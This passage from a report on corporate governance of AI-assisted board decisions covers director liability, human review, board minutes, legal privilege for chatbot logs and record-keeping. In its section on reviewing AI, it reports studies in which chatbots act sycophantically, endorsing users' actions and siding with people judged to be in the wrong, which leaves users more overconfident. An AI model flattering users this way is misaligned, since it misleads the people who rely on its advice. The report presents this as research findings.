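The comparison is useful because it looks past the formal vote, and it fits the older company cases. The officers in *Clarke Memorial College* had formal power to make the sale, but the Delaware court still asked whether the board had made the decision that was its to make.

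However, boards don't have the problem that the Court solved in *SCHUFA*. The Court wanted to make sure that somebody answered to OQ for the score. When a board follows a recommendation, the directors already answer to the company for the result. Calling the recommendation "the decision" would only be another way of saying that the directors had abdicated, and it would not make the software liable. Article 22 also doesn't cover a choice of land, because that is not a decision about a person.

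The rate of agreement with the system also proves less in a boardroom than in a bank. A bank that refuses almost everybody with a low score is probably applying a cut-off. A board that approves 40 sites out of 40 may be doing the same, or it may have a good system and managers who withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. Directors who visited the sites, asked about flooding and made the seller repair a road exercised judgment even though they never voted no. Rejections don't prove judgment either, because a board could reject every tenth site just to look independent.

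Directors who have always agreed with an AI system's recommendations should therefore treat that record as a warning sign. They should ask when their own view last led them to change anything, and a court might well ask them the same question.

### When a breach becomes a director's problem

Fines under the AI Act and the GDPR normally fall on the company, but the financial and cybersecurity rules can also apply to directors personally. Article 50(5) of DORA lets authorities penalise individual members of the management body who are responsible for a breach, though Few-Wiegratz notes that this depends on conditions in national law. NIS2 requires member states to ensure that management bodies "can be held liable" for their companies' breaches of the security rules. Bastion's *NIS 2 Management Liability* adds that national authorities may be able to ban individuals temporarily from management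 at the most important companies.

In Australia, a separate law, the Financial Accountability Regime, makes every director of a bank, large insurer or pension fund trustee personally accountable. Directors must act with due care and take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to the firm's financial soundness. APRA's letter is not binding, but a director who ignored repeated warnings about an AI lending system could be disqualified under this law. British senior managers face similar personal sanctions.

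Directors elsewhere usually face liability only under ordinary company law. Uber's parent is a Delaware corporation, so shareholders who wanted its directors to repay the Dutch fine would normally have to prove bad faith. The fine alone would not prove it, but shareholders might succeed if a memo had told the board in 2019 that the suspensions were illegal and the board had then done nothing for three years. In Australia, ASIC could rely on *Cassimatis* and argue that careful directors would not have exposed the company to such a foreseeable breach.

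A British company might have trouble recovering a fine from its directors even if they were careless. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal stopped the supermarket from recovering a competition law penalty from its former directors and employees, because the wrongdoing was legally the company's own. Later decisions have made the law on illegal conduct more flexible, so the same reasoning may not apply to a data protection fine.

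### Who must review, and when

DLA Piper considers that the AI Act and data protection law are converging on the same practical expectations. That is largely true of the reviewer's skills and authority, but the two laws differ considerably on timing.

| Rule | Who reviews | When | Competence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA and NIS2 | The board | When approving the company's measures, and regularly afterwards | Enough knowledge and training to assess the risks | To approve or change the measures, not individual outputs |
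| APRA's letter | The board for strategy; unspecified people for high-risk decisions | Continuous monitoring; no set time for individual decisions | Directors must know enough to challenge managers | To act when defined triggers show a problem |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the company assigns | While the system is in use, but not necessarily for each output | Training, and an understanding of the system's limits | To disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system |
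| GDPR, Article 22 | A person who considers the individual case | Before the decision takes effect, or on request if the contract or consent exception applies | Enough to assess the case, according to European guidelines | To change the decision |
| UK draft guidance | A person who considers the individual case | Before every decision takes effect, if it is not to count as solely automated | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | To change the decision |

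Suppose a British bank's software refuses 2,000 personal loans a month. If the bank wants none of these refusals to count as solely automated, somebody has to consider each one before the applicant hears of it. At 15 minutes each, that takes 500 hours a month, the work of three to four full-time employees. The bank can instead let the software refuse applicants, tell them software made the decision and offer a human review. If 5% of them ask for one, the reviews take 25 hours a month.

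A bank in Germany could choose the cheaper option only if it fitted one of the exceptions in Article 22. From December 2027, the bank may also need people to oversee the system as a whole. Neither bank's directors have to read any of the 2,000 applications, but they should know which option their managers have chosen and whether reviewers have 15 minutes or 30 seconds for each case.

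## Does human review catch an AI system's mistakes?

People who review an AI system's output catch some of its mistakes but also overturn some of its correct answers. In many experiments, the final decisions were worse than the system's own. The oversight rules for high-risk AI are based on the assumption that a competent person with time and authority makes decisions safer. That is sometimes true, but a bank that gives its reviewers 15 minutes for every loan refusal may meet a legal standard without making its decisions more accurate.

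No published study seems to have observed a real board checking a real AI system's advice. The nearest evidence comes from managers who forecast a share price, a comparison of simulated boards, and experiments on recruiters, bankers and doctors. There is also one well-documented disaster, at the British Post Office.

### How a careful reviewer can add errors

Suppose a lender's AI system approves 10,000 loans, and 5% of them are bad. A reviewer looks at every one. She catches 40% of the bad loans but also refuses 3% of the good ones. (All the loan figures in this section are illustrative.)

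The reviewer stops 200 of the 500 bad loans and lets 300 through. She also wrongly refuses 285 of the 9,500 good loans. The lender ends up with 585 wrong decisions instead of 500, and its error rate rises from 5% to 5.85%. She is right about 97% of the good loans, but there are 19 good loans for every bad one, so she wrongly refuses more good loans than the number of bad loans she stops.

More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct answers that she overturns. The final error rate is then:

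*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. To meet that condition, this reviewer would have to catch more than 57% of the bad loans or refuse fewer than about 2.1% of the good ones.

| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Final error rate | Does review lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 5.85% | No |
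| 5% | 70% | 3% | 4.35% | Yes |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 3.95% | Yes |
| 20% | 40% | 3% | 14.4% | Yes |
| 1% | 40% | 3% | 3.57% | No |

Some errors also cost more than others. If a bad loan loses the lender $100,000 and refusing a good one loses it $5,000 in profit, the reviewer saved the lender $20 million and cost it about $1.4 million. The lender should keep her, even though the error rate went up.

### Managers who consulted ChatGPT

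Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the participants saw a chart of the recent price and made a forecast, then either discussed it with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT before making a second forecast.

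A month later, the researchers compared the forecasts with the actual price. The managers who had used ChatGPT had become more optimistic, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who had talked to colleagues had become more cautious and more accurate. Dataconomy reports that the ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion group gave fewer.

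Nvidia's price had been rising steeply, and the chart may have misled ChatGPT. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extend recent trends too far when they forecast share returns, and that they produce overconfident forecasts.

One company's share price over one month is a narrow test, and the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate if the price had jumped. The models were also older than those that directors use now. The finding about confidence is probably more useful to boards, because it depends less on how Nvidia's shares happened to perform. A director who consults a chatbot before a meeting may arrive too sure of the answer. Discussion with the other directors might correct that, but the experiment did not test discussion after consulting a chatbot.

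### Human boards and a simulated one

Researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton gave the same business case to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots. Stern (2026) reports in *Aye, robot*, an article in the Institute of Directors' magazine, that human experts and AI assessors scored the meetings on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts and the chair's performance.

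The AI board did better on almost everything. The assessors wrote that the human boards "hesitated and circled around options" and showed "limited engagement with the pre-read", meaning they had not absorbed their papers. The AI board quoted figures from the documents and resolved discrepancies between them during the meeting. It was weaker on the informal and interpersonal side of governance.

The assessors saw only one AI board, and they judged how well each board discussed an exercise, not how a real company performed afterwards. Language models are good at producing clear, orderly discussion, so the criteria may have favoured them. The humans also did not review the AI board's work. But the comment about the papers is relevant to review, because directors who have not absorbed the papers cannot notice that an AI system has misread them.

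INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, concludes that AI boards can already help with planning but will not replace human ones. Valery Yakubovich, one of the lead researchers, told Stern that he could not see when anyone would be sure that AI would act "without major or obvious mistakes". He expects that much of people's future work will be making sure they are in the right place to catch those mistakes.

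### Recruiters and bankers who knew about the bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of oversight that the AI Act requires for hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

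About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals given the generic system followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Those who decided alone had tended to favour women, while those with the generic system favoured men. Even when a system graded one applicant clearly higher, both groups chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. They therefore let in some of the system's bias and lost much of its accuracy. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not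 enough to prevent discrimination.

The professionals and the systems judged applicants on the same few characteristics, such as age, education and income, so a reviewer who disagreed was mostly substituting a personal preference. But a board usually knows things that its AI system doesn't. The experiment also used simple statistical models and stakes of a few euros, so its exact percentages should not be applied to a boardroom.

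In later interviews, 13 of the participants asked for better guidance on when to override a system, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Boards also struggle to get feedback. Directors may wait years to learn whether a takeover worked, and they seldom find out what would have happened if they had bought a company they rejected.

### How often experts accept bad advice

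Several 2026 studies measure automation bias more directly. In one, *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts made 560 AI-supported assessments of whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. They changed their answer to match the system's in 67 cases, correcting a mistake in 29 and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 were about 7% of all assessments, and the rate must have been higher among those where the system was wrong. Under time pressure, such errors were no more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

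Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, though cadets differ from the public in other ways. The study did not count people who failed to notice something the system had left out, which is the bigger danger for a director reading an AI summary of a board pack.

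Reviewers also avoid corrections that make work for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if this took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In a boardroom, rejecting a recommendation may require another paper and meeting, and may annoy the chief executive.

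### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized improvement. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

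Which result matters depends on what the combination of person and AI would replace. The first result is encouraging if directors would otherwise have valued a takeover target without AI. But if a bank would otherwise have let software alone decide on loans, the second result suggests that adding a human reviewer may make the decisions worse.

Results vary widely around the averages, which combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, and the second average is based on only 54 experiments. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers made only small checks. However, the same team found a similar pattern in 2024, in an almost entirely different set of studies that mostly used older kinds of AI. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), that earlier analysis found a gain of 0.46 over the better partner when people were more accurate than the AI, and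 a loss of 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from 2026 in which AI opinions improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors using AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. It also cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations. Explanations can therefore help on average and still lead a reviewer to accept a mistake.

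### When the system agrees with its reviewer

A director might test a plan by asking a chatbot to criticise it. This works badly if the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with or flatter its users.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and others since replaced by newer versions. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Given posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

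The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became 25% to 62% more convinced that they were right, depending on the experiment, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated those replies as better and trusted the model more. Telling them that a reply came from AI made no significant difference. The effect was stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective.

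A quarrel between friends is very different from a takeover, and chatbots do sometimes disagree with executives, as ChatGPT at first did with those at Krafton. But a director who sees a chatbot as a neutral judge may be especially easy to reassure. If it restates her own opinion in better prose, she may treat the answer as independent confirmation and defend the plan more firmly at the meeting.

### What the Post Office's board was told

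The Post Office is a state-owned British company, and self-employed sub-postmasters run most of its branches. From 1999 it used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon was ordinary software, not AI. When it showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often blamed the sub-postmaster. The BBC's *Ex-Post Office chair denies hiding key Horizon report* says that 700 sub-postmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015 because of incorrect Horizon data.

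The official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

In 2013 the investigation firm Second Sight was examining Horizon. Shortly before its interim report came out, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, briefed the Post Office board. The minutes record her telling the directors that the investigation had found no systemic issues. She mentioned two known "anomalies" and said the business had made sure no sub-postmaster was out of pocket. The interim report then identified several bugs that raised doubts about the data behind the prosecutions.

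The board met again on 16 July. BBC correspondent Simpson (2024) reports that Susan Crichton, the company's top lawyer, was due to present a paper on Horizon and past prosecutions. According to Vennells's evidence, the chair, Alice Perkins, kept Crichton out of the meeting, and Vennells presented it herself, although she was not a lawyer.

One board paper said the company was preparing for claims of wrongful conviction, while its public position was still that no convictions were unsafe. Law Gazette's *Alice Perkins, who was chair of the Post Office board* quotes Perkins's explanation that the directors "were just accepting what we were being told by the general counsel". It also reports that, according to a note of a lawyers' meeting, the board wanted to sack Second Sight. At a Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry hearing in 2024, the questioner pointed out that the company had kept relying on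 Fujitsu for the data and analysis it used in its work with Second Sight.

Perkins's successor, Tim Parker, commissioned another review from a senior lawyer, Jonathan Swift. In 2016 Swift warned that there might have been miscarriages of justice, and that the Post Office needed to find out how often and why Fujitsu had altered branch accounts remotely. The full board never saw his report. Parker said he had followed the advice of the company's lawyers in not sharing it. Post Office Scandal's *Secret 2016 Post Office Chairman's Report Not Shared With PO Board* reproduces a 2020 letter in which a senior civil servant told him this was a mistake. Until 2019 the company fought a lawsuit by sub-postmasters partly by arguing that secret remote access was impossible, according to Post Office Scandal Project's *The Swift Review* (2022).

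The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has published only the first volume of its final report, which covers the human impact and compensation, so its full findings on the board are still to come. But the evidence already shows that people caught Horizon's errors. Second Sight found bugs, and Swift saw what they might mean. The directors heard about Second Sight's review mostly from managers who had defended the system, and they never received Swift's.

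AI could make directors even more dependent on what managers choose to tell them. In a theoretical paper also called *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, Ferreira and Li (2026) argue that a chief executive with a private AI adviser needs the board's advice less, and so has less reason to share information with directors.

### Is human review just a formality?

*Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the usual definition of a "human in the loop" is so vague that it is practically meaningless. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in companies, cites research showing that compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

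On this view, review mainly shifts blame to the reviewer. The bank can tell its regulator that a person approved every decision. If a decision turns out badly, the bank can say the reviewer should have noticed, even if she had 30 seconds to check it and her manager discouraged objections.

The more favourable view is that review fails when reviewers lack time, independent information or authority, and that companies can supply all three. Some evidence supports this. Time pressure made the medical experts' mistakes larger, and the managers who talked to colleagues improved their forecasts. At the Post Office, two reviews found serious problems, but the reviewers had no power to make the company act.

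Independent information is probably the most important of the three. The recruiters and bankers had full authority to reject a recommendation, but they had the same facts as the system and used them less well. The garden centres' director knew that the rival was losing a car park, a fact the system did not have. However, none of these studies gave reviewers all three advantages and then counted the errors, so the favourable view is still partly untested. A company has little basis for claiming that reviewers make its decisions safer unless it has measured the errors they catch and the correct recommendations they overturn.

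### When the system is better than its reviewer

As an AI system improves, its reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that she could wrongly overturn. If the lender's system were wrong only 1% of the time, there would be 100 bad loans among the 10,000. The same reviewer would stop 40 of them and wrongly refuse 297 good ones. To prevent more errors than she introduced, she would have to refuse fewer than about 0.4% of the good loans. She might also catch a smaller share of the bad ones, because the remaining mistakes would probably be harder to spot and she would have little reason to look closely at a loan after seeing 99 correct answers.

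Reviewing fewer cases may be better. If 300 of the 500 bad loans in the earlier example are among 1,000 unusual applications, a reviewer who checks only those 1,000 stops 120 bad loans and wrongly refuses 21 good ones. The lender then makes 401 wrong decisions, compared with 585 if she checks everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, though this was only an association. The lender would also need a reliable way to tell which applications were unusual.

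An AI system that is accurate in ordinary cases may not be accurate in a crisis. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that in a 2024 simulation of the car industry, AI models beat human players at running a company but faltered when unpredictable shocks hit. Current models are much stronger, but testing one only on normal years would still reveal little about how it would handle a shock.

A lender can measure whether its system is more accurate than its staff, because it makes thousands of similar loans and soon learns which borrowers repay. If the system is clearly better, it is hard to justify having staff approve every loan for the sake of accuracy. A board that buys one company every five years can't make the same comparison, so it has a stronger reason to keep reviewing the system's advice on takeovers, even though it has no good evidence that its own judgment is better.

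## How can a board review and challenge an AI-supported decision, and prove that it did?

A board can examine each purchase properly and leave evidence that it did, even if it can't measure whether its reviews improve its decisions. No statute lists the steps for doing this when AI has shaped the proposal. The advice comes mostly from professional bodies and is consistent with the legal protections for directors, which depend on what the directors themselves considered.

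### One assumption worth $114 million

The managers of a pet supply company want to buy a chain of veterinary clinics for $400 million. An AI system built the valuation. It forecasts that the clinics will produce $20 million in cash next year and that this will grow by 5% a year forever. It uses a discount rate of 10%, the yearly return the company would want from an investment this risky.

Next year's $20 million is worth $20 million ÷ 1.10 today. The following year's $21 million is worth $21 million ÷ 1.10², and so on. Each amount is slightly smaller than the one before, and the endless series adds up to a short formula:

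value = cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

With these figures, the value is $20 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $400 million. The price looks fair, and the managers recommend the purchase.

One director asks where the 5% came from. The finance director checks and finds that the system averaged the chain's growth over five years when the chain kept opening new clinics. The forecast includes no money for opening more, and the existing clinics grew by about 3% a year.

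| Growth rate | Value | Shortfall against the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 million | none |
| 4% | $333 million | $67 million |
| 3% | $286 million | $114 million |

Growth matters this much because the formula divides by the gap between the two rates, and a small change in growth changes that gap by a large proportion. If the $20 million were 5% too high, correcting it would lower the value by only $20 million. To ask her question, the director only had to notice that a business growing by 5% for ever would probably outgrow the economy, which she could do without understanding the AI system.

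The answer doesn't prove that the purchase is a bad idea. At 3% growth, the clinics would be worth $400 million if they produced $28 million next year, so the board asks whether the managers can find another $8 million a year. They can find $1 million by combining the two companies' purchasing, which raises the value to $300 million. The board rejects the $400 million price and authorises an offer of up to $280 million, to leave a margin for error.

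### What management should disclose

The director could question the growth rate because the board paper showed it. New Zealand's Institute of Directors advises managers to label AI-assisted content, cite sources, disclose assumptions and possible biases, and stress-test what the AI recommends. Andrew Lumsden, a lawyer writing for the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), says boards need to know why managers used AI, how they tested it, where people overrode it and who is responsible for it.

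For the clinics, a useful note in the board paper might read:

> The finance team used an AI system to read five years of accounts and build the forecast. Two analysts traced the $20 million to the audited accounts. Nobody outside the team has checked the growth rate. The system proposed a discount rate of 11%, and the head of acquisitions changed it to 10%. The finance director is responsible for the valuation.

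The board should ask separately about the fourth sentence. At 11%, with growth still at 5%, the clinics would be worth $333 million, so a human added $67 million to the system's valuation. The head of acquisitions may have had a good reason, but the board should hear it. The board would not have learned of the change from a label that said only "prepared with AI assistance", and such labels will become less useful as managers use AI for nearly everything. The note should focus on the few figures on which the decision depends.

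The Institute of Directors also wants directors to say at the start of a meeting when and how they used AI to prepare. This lets the others check what a colleague has learned from it. If one director has read in a chatbot's answer that the clinics' best vets are leaving, the managers should have a chance to say whether that is true.

### Reading first, then testing

The Institute of Directors warns that none of its suggestions for using AI removes the obligation to read board papers in full. Justice Lee took a similar view in *Bekier*. According to Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026), he remarked that directors must receive information in a form they can digest without having AI summarise it.

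*Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by two professional bodies, the AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia, points out that the summaries in board software may omit or misstate important issues. It suggests using the summaries to find things in the papers. That seems about right for a 400-page pack, where a director may want to find every mention of the clinics' debts.

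AI can be more useful after the directors have read the papers. AICD's *AI use by directors and boards*, published in December 2025, describes a hypothetical board considering an acquisition in Asia. Its directors query a private AI system that holds the company's old board papers, and learn that an earlier board looked at a similar deal. They then ask the managers for a paper about it, which lets the managers correct the AI's answer and gives every director the same information. AICD worries that without this step, directors who use AI to dig through operational detail will start doing the managers' job.

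Somebody outside the deal team should also test the valuation. For a $400 million purchase, the board could hire an independent valuer and withhold the AI system's answer until the valuer has reached their own. Asking a second chatbot to review the same paper is a much weaker test, because it starts from the same 5%. AICD says that directors who give similar prompts to generative AI will probably get different outputs because of built-in randomness, but both chatbots' answers would still rely on the same paper.

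### Hearing the case against

Bell calls healthy disagreement the "crucible" of the boardroom. He cites research suggesting that boards work better when directors disagree about the task, but not when they dislike each other. He worries that AI will weaken this debate because it writes with "great confidence and clarity of language", as the most accomplished fraudsters do, and people defer to confidence. Directors who depend on it too much may also lose some of their skill.

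Bell's example is Vital, Deep Knowledge Ventures' non-voting algorithm. The firm's managing director said the board had agreed not to make positive investment decisions without Vital's corroboration. Bell considers this essentially a veto and hard to reconcile with collective decision-making.

Bell is also uneasy about a suggestion from Pippa Begg, chief executive of Board Intelligence, that AI on a director's laptop could interrupt a meeting to warn that the board was falling into a trap. He thinks this could stifle or steer discussion. It could, but an interruption might also start an argument that a dominant chair would have prevented. Bell quotes a commentator who thinks AI may break up groupthink around one powerful director but is just as likely to create groupthink around itself.

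Much probably depends on when the AI comes in. AICD recommends that directors give their views before anyone prompts it, to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears. It also describes two attempts to use AI as a critic:

- Women for Election, an Australian organisation, used a closed AI model at its 2025 strategy day. The model attacked the organisation's plans and then suggested how to reduce the risks, while a human facilitator wrote the prompts and interpreted the answers. It found patterns that people had overlooked. But its instant replies disrupted the conversation unless the facilitator built in pauses, and its voice was distracting.
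- Tim Trumper, an experienced chair, was about to tell a company founder that a proposal looked good. Instead he asked a model playing a well-known investor for ten ways to improve it, and shared the criticism openly with the founder, who welcomed it.

These accounts each describe a single event and come from people who chose to try the technology, and there is nothing to compare them with. They show that AI can supply objections, but not that boards make better decisions when they use it this way.

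The chair could ask one director to argue against buying the clinics, using AI to prepare. She might say that the growth came from new clinics, that the vets could leave after the sale, and that the system compared the chain only with much larger companies. The managers would then have to answer a colleague who understood the objections and could follow up on their answers.

### Writing the minutes

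Australian companies must record the proceedings and resolutions of a board meeting within a month, and the chair must sign the minutes within a reasonable time. The AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia, which took advice from barristers, recommend recording the key points of discussion and the broad reasons for each decision. Courts give minutes more weight than what directors later remember. If the minutes don't mention an issue, a court may doubt that the board considered it.

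The board of the pet-supplies company might have approved the original price with this minute:

> The board noted the valuation and approved the purchase.

AICD and Governance Institute of Australia think the word "noted" is unlikely to persuade a court that directors engaged with an important risk. A better minute of what actually happened would be:

> The directors questioned the 5% growth rate. Management confirmed that existing clinics had grown by 3%, which reduced the valuation to about $286 million, or $300 million with expected savings. The directors decided not to pay $400 million and authorised an offer of up to $280 million, to leave a margin for error.

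The second version is still short. It gives the board's reasons for departing from management's recommendation, as the two bodies advise, and it would also record any votes against the decision. It leaves out who asked the question, because the two bodies think that attributing comments to individuals discourages debate and misrepresents a collective decision. It also leaves out how long the discussion took, which is a poor measure of its quality.

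This approach has a drawback for individual directors, since a court assesses each of them separately. A director who relies on Australia's business judgment rule generally has to prove what she believed and how she informed herself, and a minute about "the directors" is weaker evidence of this for a director who said nothing. She can ask the company secretary to record her question, though AICD and Governance Institute of Australia suggest doing so with caution. She can also keep her own notes, but the other side in a lawsuit may obtain them, and any difference from the minutes could hurt her case.

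AI can draft minutes, but it may leave out the best evidence of review. The AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia warn that a system given both the board papers and a transcript may follow the papers, including management's recommendation, and miss the directors' challenges to it. A draft about the clinics could explain at length the case for paying $400 million and barely mention the question about growth. The company secretary should therefore take separate notes, and the directors should read the draft carefully before approving it.

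### How much review is enough?

Few decisions need an independent valuer and someone appointed to argue against the proposal. The effort a board puts into its review should depend on how much the company could lose, whether it could reverse the decision, and how well the system has done at the same kind of task. Accurate summaries of 200 reports are very little evidence that a system can value a company.

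| Use of AI | If it is wrong | Sensible review | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a routine report | The board can usually correct the mistake at the next meeting | Directors read the report and use the summary to find their way around it | An ordinary minute |
| Valuation for a merger or large purchase | The company may be unable to undo the deal | An independent check, less optimistic figures and a contrary case | The main assumptions, the challenges and the board's reasons |
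| Cash forecast for a solvency statement | Creditors may go unpaid | Directors examine the debts and a bad-case forecast, usually with advice | The grounds for the directors' opinion |
| Draft annual accounts | Investors and lenders may rely on false figures | Directors read and understand the accounts, and question the finance staff and auditors | The directors' own opinion, and how they settled difficult points |

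A solvency statement needs special care because it is the directors' formal opinion that the company can pay its debts. In Britain, for example, the directors of a private company can make one to reduce its share capital without going to court. They commit an offence if they file it without reasonable grounds for that opinion. An AI forecast may supply some of the grounds, but the directors should first ask how well it would hold up after a shock, such as the failure of the largest customer.

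### Guidance and board policies

This professional advice is not law, so ignoring it is not in itself a breach of duty. AICD says its report does not set out better practice, and that many of the uses it describes are experimental. Completing the New Zealand institute's one-page checklist does not guarantee safety, because a board could tick every box without anyone asking about the 5%.

Like Justice Lee, both institutes want boards to adopt a policy on AI. Public documents suggest that boards have been slow to respond. Bell's researchers looked at 21 of Australia's largest listed companies in April 2026 and found that none of their published board charters mentioned generative AI. Some of these companies had internal AI policies that the researchers could not see.

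A policy should at least name the approved tools and the information that directors may put into them. It should also specify when directors should disclose their use of AI, who can see their prompts, and how long the company keeps them. Directors who sit on several boards need to keep each company's data separate.

Bolton (2026) reports in *Using AI on board papers* that directors of the telephone company Telstra did not use AI for their board work until the company had built them a secure system, and that they all had to complete training before they got access. Valeska Bloch, a lawyer at Allens, told Bolton that without the right barriers, even a company's own AI system can expose board papers to employees. Banning AI altogether may not work, because directors without an approved tool may secretly use an unapproved one, as Bell points out.

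### Prompts as evidence

Suppose the company buys the clinics, loses most of its money, and faces a lawsuit two years later. One director's chat log shows that she asked, two days before the meeting, "What happens to the value if growth is only 3%?", which is good evidence of care. Another director's log shows that he asked for "three clever questions about this paper" ten minutes before the meeting started. That log is embarrassing even if he had spent the weekend reading the paper, because it doesn't record that he did.

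Each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. Bell expects directors' use of AI to produce "a new avalanche of discovery". Lawyers could then cross-examine directors on their prompts. The court in *Krafton* had already used a chief executive's ChatGPT exchanges as evidence. The law firm Sidley's note *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* explains that the exchanges were not privileged because the advice had not come through a lawyer.

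Legal privilege lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. In February 2026, a New York federal court considered in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) whether it covers conversations with AI. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which he later shared with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

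Rakoff held that Heppner's conversations with Claude were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, and the conversations were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect them and disclose them to others. Rakoff found it harder to decide whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but concluded that he was not, because his lawyers had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff said, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. He also wrote that Heppner gave up any privilege in what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude.

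A related American rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it did not cover Heppner's documents either, because his lawyers had not asked for them. But on the day he issued his written reasons, a federal court in Michigan protected the ChatGPT-assisted work of a woman representing herself in an employment case. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes that court's view that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so using one did not count as showing the material to an opponent.

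According to the law firm Jones Walker, how legal privilege applies when someone with a lawyer uses a company's secure AI system at that lawyer's direction is unresolved. Boards care most about this case. Until a court decides it, a director who wants help understanding legal advice on the clinics should ask the company's lawyers. If the director pastes the advice into a public chatbot, the company could lose its privilege, although it might argue that one director had no authority to give it up.

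### Keeping records or deleting them

The main argument for deleting AI records is that people speak less freely when a machine is recording them. Simon Burns, a partner at the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, told AICD that this is "arguably the biggest risk of all" in transcribing board meetings. Directors often test an idea by defending a position they don't hold, and a transcript can make that position look like their real opinion. The transcript may also contain errors or contradict the minutes.

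The New Zealand institute therefore advises companies to delete recordings as soon as practicable. The January version of Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026) told companies to "mandate deletion" of the AI-generated material behind the minutes. In the March version, the same passage omits that instruction and advises companies to clarify which documents count as formal minutes.

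A careful director may need her prompts to prove that she was careful. A board that deletes everything loses material that could help it later, as Bell notes about a product that offers to purge its transcripts after meetings. Deletion may also be incomplete. After each meeting, the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales deletes the board papers it gave its AI adviser, Alice Ing, but AICD reports that the data "becomes inherent in the training model".

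A board can treat these records differently. The AI valuation, its inputs and any test results belong with the board paper because the directors relied on them. The company can normally delete a recording once the board has approved the minutes. It is harder to decide whether to keep directors' prompts, since there are reasonable arguments both ways, but the same rule should apply to every director so that they don't keep only the prompts that make them look good.

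A company has to suspend any such rule when a lawsuit is likely. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) describes a Delaware case about the sale of the wrestling company WWE. Controlling shareholder Vince McMahon and others set the messaging app Signal to delete messages after hours or days, although the company's lawyers had told them to preserve their messages. The court found they had been reckless. It presumed certain facts against the defendants, who could rebut them only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

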